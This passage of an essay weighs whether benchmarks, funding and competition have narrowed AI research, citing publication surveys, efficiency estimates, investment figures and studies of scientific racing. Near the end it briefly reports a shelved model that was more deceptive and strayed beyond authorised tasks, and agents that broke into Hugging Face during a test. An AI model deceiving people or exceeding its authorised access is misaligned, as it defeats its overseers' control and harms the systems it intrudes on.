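He considers the objection that researchers can unconsciously design a small experiment to confirm a story they already like, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to manipulate. He answers that they should state the expected pattern in advance and include cases where it should be absent. That would help, but someone has to enforce it. A researcher who tries ten measures of similarity and publishes the one that rises has made the same mistake as the inventor with ten tuning trials. No leaderboard rival has a reason to check her work, so his framework needs independent re-tests as much as benchmarks do.

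Hardt's and Diaz-Rodriguez's views conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking can identify a method that works and an experiment can then explain why it works. They differ over which deserves more of a field's effort, and re-tests can't settle that. Musgrave's team showed that the metric learning papers had gained little on a method from 2006, but couldn't show what the same researchers would have discovered if they had spent those years studying why so many methods reach about the same accuracy, a question the team suggested for future work. The gains on ImageNet were real, and tests on new pictures can confirm that the winning programs were better than the losing ones. Those tests can't show what other programs researchers would have written if they hadn't been working on ImageNet.

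## What publication records and efficiency measurements show about research direction

Re-tests can't show what researchers would otherwise have studied, but several groups have used the record of hundreds of thousands of papers to check whether AI research has narrowed. Narrowing doesn't necessarily mean that research was diverted, since researchers also converge when they find something that works.

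### One conference in 1990

*A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) provides a useful baseline from a time when few AI researchers competed on leaderboards. It covers 150 of the 160 papers from a leading American conference held in 1990. One person read the papers and left out ten that he didn't understand or couldn't classify. For each of the rest, he recorded what the researchers were trying to do and how they tried to convince readers that they had done it.

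Cohen found two largely separate kinds of research. In 104 papers, researchers defined a formal model or an algorithm and often proved something about it. If they gave an example, it was usually an abstract puzzle. In 37 papers, they built a larger system for a more realistic task. Only eight papers combined the two approaches.

The system builders seldom tested what they had built. Of their papers, 41% gave only a single illustrative example, and fewer than half analysed the system in any way. Across the whole conference, 133 papers contained an example, but only 25 (17%) contained a hypothesis or prediction, and four reported a negative result. The eight mixed papers did better, as five of them showed that the researchers had expected something more specific than success.

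One reader made these judgements, and nobody checked them. He was also strict, and didn't count a proof of an algorithm's worst-case running time as a prediction. But even if he overlooked as many hypotheses as he found, two-thirds of the papers would still have had none.

The shortage of explanation in AI predates most leaderboards, which makes it harder to blame on them. Diaz-Rodriguez sees a similar split today between engineers who raise scores on large systems and theorists who prove results about simplified ones. He doesn't count papers, so his description can't show whether the field has improved on Cohen's 17%.

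### What papers advertise

Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied more influential papers in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes their sample as the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. The papers were from 2008–09 and 2018–19. The team read them line by line and noted each quality the papers presented as desirable.

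*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that a 2021 preprint found performance to be the most common value, present in 87% of the papers it studied. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier period to 55% in the later one.

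In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that even a technical value such as accuracy isn't neutral. That seems right, since a researcher who pursues accuracy has less time for something else. But the 87% doesn't show that researchers gave up understanding for performance, because one paper can praise both. The sample also consists of heavily cited papers, so it is better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what most researchers did.

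*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The researchers labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to develop and test word lists for ten values. One of these values combined understanding a phenomenon with grounding work in theory. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

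Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane's team would have expected. But across the AI subfields, researchers mentioned seven of the ten values more often over the decade. If performance had been displacing the other values, most of them should have become rarer. However, abstracts are partly advertisements, and researchers can easily add a sentence about insight.

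### Topics, companies and computing power

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined which subjects AI papers covered. They identified the AI papers among the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. A program then grouped the words in the abstracts into topics, based on which words tended to occur together. After discarding vague topics, the team had more than 550.

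They measured diversity in three ways, which give different weights to how evenly papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are. One of the simplest calculations adds up the squares of the topics' shares of papers. In an invented field with 1,000 papers spread equally over four topics, the result is 4 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.25. If the field grows to 10,000 papers, with 7,000 on one topic and 1,000 on each of the others, the result rises to 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.52. The field is then much more concentrated, even though each of the three smaller topics has four times as many papers as before.

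The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 by the two measures that take account of how papers are spread across topics, as researchers took deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) into new areas. It then levelled off from 2017. Other ways of selecting papers and finding topics gave broadly the same result, though some versions showed a decline, so the evidence for narrowing is mainly a plateau. Klinger and colleagues admit that their measures are relative and so may underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field. The measures could also overestimate it, because researchers can spread across hundreds of subjects while all using the same technique.

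The difference between companies and universities was clearer. In random samples of 1,000 papers, papers involving a company were less diverse by every measure. Companies did relatively more research on advertising, recommendations and computer hardware, and less on health, law and ethics. Their papers averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and the gap remained after the team adjusted for topic.

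The difference is much less certain between individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them using 18 versions of a statistical model. Companies were narrower in 15 versions, but the difference was statistically significant in only 5. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced their research. Or perhaps large, successful groups everywhere tend to choose topics that are already producing results.

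Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured companies' resources in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), using records of hiring, model size and benchmark results. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Its models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones, and model size is a rough guide to computing power. Companies, alone or with universities, held the top result on leading benchmarks 91% of the time from 2020 on, compared with 62% before 2017.

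Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. These figures don't exactly continue Ahmed's series, because the report's "notable" models aren't the same group as his "largest" ones. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than industry did.

A few institutions also supply much of the data that machine learning researchers use. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) is an interview with the sociologist Bernard Koch, whose team found that datasets from about twelve institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use.

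This means that a university group with a good idea for an experiment on a leading model often can't run it, because the group can neither train such a model nor examine the internals of someone else's. That limits explanatory research even if nobody has lost interest in it, but it doesn't show that companies do worse science.

Newer evidence on the variety of topics is less direct. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 41 million papers, published in Nature this year, which found that scientists who use AI tools publish more individually but collectively study a narrower range of themes. But that study is about how AI affects other sciences, so it doesn't show how AI researchers choose their own problems.

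### How benchmarks might have produced a monoculture

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) is an account of why AI researchers converged. It draws on archives, interviews with 45 people from companies, universities and government, and a count of papers on five approaches among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

AI researchers could not settle what intelligence was, and DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they were funding. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers relied on atmosphere, body language and perspiration at researchers' presentations.

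Benchmarks gave everyone a quick way to agree. Two rounds of a DARPA speech recognition contest, scored with a single number, settled years of argument over statistical methods. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical program from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, although linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering". Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical program won decisively.

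For about two decades, accuracy was the most important goal but not the only one. Reviewers expected a graph showing how accuracy improved with the number of training examples, which encouraged researchers to invent methods that needed little data. Theorists favoured methods that were simple or came with guarantees. Because computers were slow and datasets were small, several families of methods reached similar accuracy, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds.

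In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but its makers used graphics chips to train a version with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Other researchers learned that a bigger network with more data would usually get a better score.

For researchers whose careers depend on beating the record, the safest plan is to slightly improve the system that currently holds it. Companies have a similar reason to prefer scale. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that more data and computation were "the path of least resistance" because they guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

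On this account, AI researchers gave up other goals for accuracy. Large networks are complex, hard to interpret, and need enormous amounts of data and electricity. In a 2017 prize lecture, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under the street light. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper by the two sociologists, adds that the process reinforces itself. Reviewers find it hard to judge an opaque network by anything except its score, so they rely on scores even more, which favours the most accurate opaque networks.

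The publication counts fit this account. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, the year that *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats as the start of the new era, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson describe those approaches as having faded away. Their share of papers did fall, because AI was growing so fast, but the level count also means that about as many people as before were writing about the older methods, and that most newcomers chose deep learning.

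### Or did deep learning simply work?

The rival explanation is that researchers saw a better method and adopted it. AlexNet got 15.3% of the pictures wrong on the ImageNet contest's main measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson themselves say that no other family of methods could make such good use of graphics chips and large datasets. The gains on ImageNet also held up when other researchers tested the programs on new photographs, so researchers were responding to a real improvement.

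Not all researchers were eager to converge on deep learning, either. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to change people's minds. He thinks the change might otherwise have taken many more years.

People who use these methods without competing on leaderboards seem to have switched to deep learning where it served them better. This suggests that deep learning did not win only because of how researchers score one another, since practical users would then have been slow to adopt it. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and speech recognition products had switched even earlier. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists still use the older methods where training a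 deep network is impractical or where they care about something besides accuracy.

But "worked" here mostly means "was more accurate", which is what benchmarks measure. A hospital that must explain its decisions, or a laboratory with only 200 examples, might have judged the methods differently. Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to how methods will compare in the long run. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a method called the support vector machine seemed stronger on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved away from neural networks. This was reasonable given what computers could then do, but it proved to be a wrong judgment about the next twenty years.

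The success of deep learning is enough to explain why researchers adopted it. Koch and Peterson's theory is more useful for explaining why so many of them then competed to improve scores instead of trying to find out why it worked, though Cohen's survey suggests that benchmarks reinforced a habit researchers already had.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about benchmarks' shortcomings. More than half dated from 2023 or later. This rise may not mean that a larger share of researchers were worried, because the team found the publications by following citations from well-known papers, and the number of AI papers of every kind was also growing rapidly.

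### Keeping unfashionable ideas alive

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been extraordinarily effective, and that convergence on good methods is one cause of the narrowing. They worry about ideas that score badly now but turn out to matter later, often for another purpose. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. For example, bones in the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw.

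They give several examples from AI. Graphics chips were designed to draw pictures. The attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the relevant parts of its input, came out of research on machine translation and is now the core of language models. A version of it also helped AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a form of long-term memory. It attracted little interest for about a decade, but was later used to run voice assistants.

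The paper, whose authors include Joel Lehman of the robot maze experiments, proposes changes to how conferences and funders choose work. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best from each ranking. It could draw lots among papers that reviewers rate about equally, since those ratings are noisy. Some venues would protect work that can't yet be compared with the best-performing method. Funders would support such work over long periods, but with a time limit and a later review of the results.

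All the examples succeeded, which means that the existing system kept them alive. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and say that nobody can list the innovations that researchers never pursued. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will prove essential. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help in deciding how much to spend. For each network that was ahead of its time, there may have been fifty ideas that deserved to be ignored, and they offer no way to tell them apart in advance.

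Patient funding has at least one good precedent. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton, whose students later built AlexNet. One success doesn't show how well such funding pays off on average. But the programme cost very little compared with what companies now spend on a single model, so a funder could afford many failures.

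### What a sixfold gain in efficiency means

Measurements of algorithmic efficiency indicate that AI methods kept improving, which suggests that researchers were doing more than adding computers to an old idea.

Algorithmic efficiency compares how much computing different methods need to reach the same level of performance. Suppose training a model to a certain standard took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in December 2024. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model could reach that standard with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2025 and about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in December 2026. A laboratory that used the same amount of computing each year would instead get a better model, which would have needed six times as much computing with the previous year's methods.

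Sixfold a year is roughly what Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have seldom taken the same tests. The team linked the tests through models that had taken more than one of them, and gave each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

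where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1 and the model is two points abler than that, it should score 88%. With all the models on one scale, the team could compare how much computing it took to reach the same ability in different years.

A year later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

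To see what "dominated" could mean, suppose a laboratory's methods improve sixfold in a year while its computing triples. Together, these changes are equivalent to an 18-fold increase in computing under the old methods. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions can be compared using logarithms. Log 6 ÷ log 18 is 0.62, so by this measure better methods account for 62% of the gain.

Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models used. If their estimates are three times too high for a new model but correct for an old one, the improvement in methods looks three times too small. If the estimates are too high by the same factor for both models, the error cancels out. Anthropic has the true figures, and outsiders can't check most of them.

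These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has stagnated, or that its researchers took the easy option and only bought more chips. Even so, Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if finding a better method takes many experiments.

An efficiency estimate depends on the tests behind it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score can, under the right conditions, predict performance on more data of the same kind, but that a claim about progress on a broader ability needs further assumptions and evidence for them. If developers train a small model on material that closely resembles the tests, it will reach a given score with less computing, and some of the apparent efficiency gain will come from preparing for those tests. Better training data also counts as an algorithmic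 gain, although many people wouldn't call it an algorithm.

### Better methods and better explanations

A laboratory might try 200 mixtures of training text and find one that halves the computing it needs, without knowing why that mixture is better. Two or three such finds a year would be enough for a sixfold gain in efficiency. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic rigour, which concerns establishing scientific understanding, from operational rigour, which concerns reliable performance. The laboratory could make a sixfold gain every year and improve only its operational rigour.

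Researchers had trouble explaining where the efficiency gains came from. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations of important innovations in small models to account for this gain. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the gain unexplained.

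The team then trained models of different sizes and found that some improvements are worth more in larger models. The biggest of these was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from an older type descended from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's. Including that switch, the team could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. The field's methods had improved enormously for years while researchers poorly understood why, and an experiment that set no records was needed to identify the causes.

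Researchers who make their methods more efficient year after year presumably understand something about where to look for improvements. But neither the efficiency figures nor the models they describe can show how much these researchers understand.

### Research that never becomes a paper

All the counts of papers leave out research that companies don't publish. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged this in their study, when companies were still fairly open. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data. Counting topics on arXiv would miss many of the improvements that Kaplan describes.

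Publication records could overstate or understate the share of research that explains why something works, because they leave out unpublished studies. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers in a year, 200 of them explanatory, and companies keep another 400 studies secret. Explanatory work is 20% of what was published, but its share of all the research could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the secret studies are explanatory, to 43%, if all of them are.

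Secrecy may also hide the most useful explanations. A company that discovers why its training method works can use that knowledge to design its next model, so it has more to lose by publishing the reason than by publishing the score. Even if the company understands its models very well, other researchers can't test or build on that understanding until somebody publishes or rediscovers it.

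## How funding, competition and open-source release reward visible results

A laboratory that keeps its explanations secret still has to persuade investors to fund its next model, customers to use it and good researchers to join. All of these people can see that a model has set a record, but few of them could judge an explanation even if the laboratory shared it.

### Who pays, and what they can see

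Companies pay for most research on the leading models. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Public funding is much smaller. The US National Science Foundation has about $8.75 billion in 2026 for all the sciences it funds, an amount the four companies spend in a little over four days. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because most of the companies' money buys data centres, and much of that capacity serves customers.

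Because a young laboratory has no revenue, investors can judge it only by evidence such as benchmark scores, demonstrations, the founders' past work and the people it has hired. A startup typically raises money every year or two, so it needs something new to show that often, even if its investors will wait ten years for a profit.

Funding occasionally depends explicitly on a milestone. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that those conditions could include a stock market listing or the arrival of AGI.

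The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that predictions of imminent AGI have a "market-preserving function". As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for bigger data centres. The motive is plausible, and the institute gives examples of executives making such predictions to investors. But it doesn't show that these predictions changed any laboratory's research.

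In the 1980s, the US military's wish for demonstrations changed the research it funded. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent a billion dollars on advanced computing, including a vehicle that would drive itself. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the programme, that the vehicle's contractor, Martin Marietta, had to meet a series of demonstration dates. Its engineers wrote their own vision software to meet them, and had little time to bring in the more ambitious methods that universities were developing under the same programme. The vehicle met its first deadline in 1985 by following a road for a kilometre at about walking pace.

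### Billions without a product

Investors have also put a lot of money into AI companies that show the public almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 and promised that it would release nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people. By late November 2026 it hadn't released a model, a product or a paper. Investors had raised its valuation from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion seven months later, though it had published nothing in that time to explain the increase.

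Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 because he thought large language models were a dead end. The Next Web (2026) reported that he also thought he could build something better faster outside the company. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which use video and physical interaction to learn how the world changes. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. LeCun has indicated that a product may be about five years away, though he told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* finds that AMI has so far produced only theory papers, with no downloadable model or demonstration.

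The table uses figures from FutureSearch's pages on these two companies and from its wider comparison, FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

| Company | Founder | Raised | Public output by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | none |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | an open-weight model, Beam 1.0 |
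| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | more than $2 billion | a model, Inkling, and a service for adapting models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | no product |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | theory papers |

Together the five have raised about $17 billion, a little over 2% of what the four big companies plan to spend this year. Still, their funding shows that a laboratory can raise money for research without a public demonstration, at least if a famous person runs it.

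The founders' fame comes largely from earlier demonstrations. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in SSI in July, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever for breakthroughs "beginning with AlexNet", the network that set the ImageNet record in 2012. An unknown researcher with the same idea as Sutskever would probably have to build something first. SSI did show its work to NVIDIA, which says it invested after getting "rare access" to the company's research. NVIDIA didn't disclose the amount, which eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put at $5 billion.

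A private viewing can be better evidence than a public demonstration if the visitors are experts who can ask difficult questions. But NVIDIA also makes the chips that SSI will use, and it has invested in Thinking Machines, which plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA systems. Under a September 2025 letter of intent, NVIDIA (2025) planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of NVIDIA systems. Each milestone was therefore working data-centre capacity rather than a research result.

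A chip maker benefits from methods that need many chips. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the hardware of the day, as deep learning suited graphics chips. NVIDIA's investments could similarly favor methods that need many of its chips, but nobody has shown that they do, and the company also invested in AMI, which rejects the most popular use of NVIDIA's chips.

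Other world-model companies have raised money without a clear product. The startup Overworld builds video game scenes that change as a player moves through them, and its founder told Fortune (2026) that no other world model lets you "just walk through doors". Venture capitalists are interested even though the near-term uses are less obvious than those of coding tools. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers don't know exactly what such companies are planning, and suggests that the companies are afraid of being copied.

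FutureSearch argues that investing in these laboratories is a bet that AI progress will slow down, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will reach superintelligence long before these laboratories do. Investors might have other reasons, such as the chance that a bigger company will buy the laboratory. But a ten-year plan does assume that nobody will make it pointless well before it is finished.

Companies without a product don't have to give demonstrations, but they haven't yet published much science either. Only AMI has published the kind of explanatory work that critics want.

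Large revenues can also pay for slow research. Google's advertising business covered DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year while it was developing AlphaFold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion went on the final training of released models, and the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. Some of those experiments may only have compared training methods, but OpenAI could afford a great deal of work that would bring it no public recognition.

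### Racing to solve a protein

A well-funded laboratory may still hurry if it thinks a rival is close. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this affects the quality of work in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, the collection AlphaFold learned from. They chose this field because, unlike AI research, it has an objective score for how well each project was done. One part of the score is resolution, the finest detail the experimental data can show, which a scientist can't improve by writing a better paper.

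In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project before publishing. More time gives a better result, but also gives a rival more time to publish first. In a simplified version, quality grows as the square root of the months *m* spent on the project, and rivals publish at a steady rate of *h* a month. The chance of still being first after *m* months is *e*<sup>−*hm*</sup>. If only the first team gets any credit, the expected reward is

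√*m* × *e*<sup>−*hm*</sup>,

which is highest when *m* = 1/(2*h*). At a rate of 5% a month, the scientist should spend ten months. If the project attracts more rivals and the rate rises to 10%, she should stop after five months, and quality falls by 29%. Since the most promising projects attract the most rivals, the model predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important proteins.

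Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein had looked by predicting how often other researchers would cite its structure. They based these predictions on facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than teams working on those at the 10th. They also finished more than two months sooner, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

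Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality. Adjusting for size and other signs of complexity made little difference, but such adjustments can miss something, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race. The US government funds these groups to map a wide variety of proteins, and they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Their work on unpromising proteins was similar in quality to that of other scientists, but as the proteins became more promising, quality fell faster among the scientists who were competing.

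After subtracting the pattern in the government-funded groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months, about a fifth of the usual time. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for promising and unpromising structures, that loss would make an average promising structure worse than about two-thirds of the unpromising ones. Hill and Stein consider their estimate of competition's effect conservative, because the government-funded scientists may also care a little about being first.

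Other scientists eventually redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The first teams could have avoided much of that cost by taking a few more months.

The scientists may also have feared being scooped more than they needed to. In *Scooped!*, a companion study, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though they were about 20% less likely to get into a leading journal. Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, stresses that researchers with different incentives did better work in the same field. Funders can therefore weaken competition for credit.

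The conditions for a race are similar in AI, where laboratories can't see one another's progress and the most valuable projects attract the most rivals. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields. Those who read that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks, so the effect probably isn't limited to protein research.

The size of the effect could be quite different in AI, though. AI companies compete mainly for customers and can update a model a few weeks after launch, whereas a biologist needs a new experiment. On the other hand, biologists had reason to return to an old structure because the protein hadn't changed. Few researchers return to a language model after its successor comes out, so a rushed experiment on it may never be repeated carefully.

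### Launch dates and closed papers

AI companies have timed launches around their rivals. In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard the day before Microsoft presented an AI version of its search engine, Bing. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The mistake cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, about $100 billion in market value in one day.

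OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had fit the main safety tests into a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the testers had finished. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's models, down from months previously.

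A rival's success can also change what people work on. In December 2025, after Google released its strong Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other work, including advertising and shopping tools. This mostly took people away from other products. The reports don't show how many explanatory experiments stopped, if any.

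The effect on publication is better documented. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details. Sutskever, who was still at OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years. His own company has since withheld much more than OpenAI did.

Google DeepMind has also become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month wait before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, along with a stricter internal review. Current and former staff said it had become harder to publish results that made Gemini look bad. One doubted that the company would now publish the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which every rival has used since. A person close to DeepMind said the new rules saved researchers from working on papers the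 company would never approve, and that it still published hundreds a year.

That defence partly supports the critics' case. If researchers avoid a subject because they expect management to block the paper, competition has affected what they study as well as what they publish. The size of the change is unclear, because they may still study the subject for internal use and the Financial Times relied mostly on anonymous sources.

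Stanford researchers and their collaborators score companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score in their Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because they changed some of the questions and companies.

### What rivals correct

Competitors also have the strongest reason to check a company's claims. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called Kevin Weil's mistaken announcement about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems "embarrassing". Most of the people who documented Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena worked for another company on the leaderboard. They had a motive to make Meta look bad, but they published data that others could examine.

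A competitor can also undo secrecy by finding and publishing the same ideas. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it did not explain how it had trained the model and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results, for anyone to study. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, confirmed that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Hiding a useful idea is less worthwhile when it may protect a company's lead for only a few months, although many ideas are much harder to guess from the outside.

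Even in fierce competition, laboratories don't always launch a model as soon as they can. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

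The decision came two months after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the platform Hugging Face during a test, when another incident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. The case shows that safety tests can stop a launch, but not whether a company would wait six months while a rival took its customers, or wait at all to understand a model that had passed the tests.

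### What an open release earns

A company that releases a model openly gives up some control over it in exchange for attention. Developers download it, build products on it and recommend it to their employers, who may then pay the company for computing or support. The company may also climb a public leaderboard and find it easier to recruit researchers who want their work known. The promise of an open release can also attract a lot of money. Reflection AI, which planned to release open-weight models, had raised most of its money by March 2026, seven months before it shipped the first one. That model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on an index where fifth place required 54.

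Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk found that more than 70% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, had no downloads, while 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. Because downloads are so concentrated, developers have good reason to put effort into getting their models noticed.

On GitHub, where programmers share code, people notice projects with many stars. A star is a bookmark that any user can give. Some investors use star counts to find promising startups, but sellers offer stars for as little as ten cents each, so 3,000 could cost $300.

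For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched public GitHub activity from 2019 to 2024 for signs of bought stars. They looked for accounts that gave a star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at nearly the same time, as if one person controlled them. After filtering out weaker cases, they found about six million suspected fake stars from roughly 300,000 accounts on more than 18,000 projects. The problem grew sharply in 2024. That July, about 16% of the projects that received at least 50 stars during the month showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

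Most of the projects with fake stars were short-lived and contained malicious software, whose makers wanted it to look popular. AI projects were among the most common of the remaining projects. Fake stars were a poor investment for a project that wanted a lasting audience. They attracted some real stars for up to two months, but several times fewer than the same number of real stars would have, and after that they seemed to do harm. The study is good evidence that people game a visible measure of popularity, but it provides little evidence about AI researchers, since most of them have presumably never bought stars.

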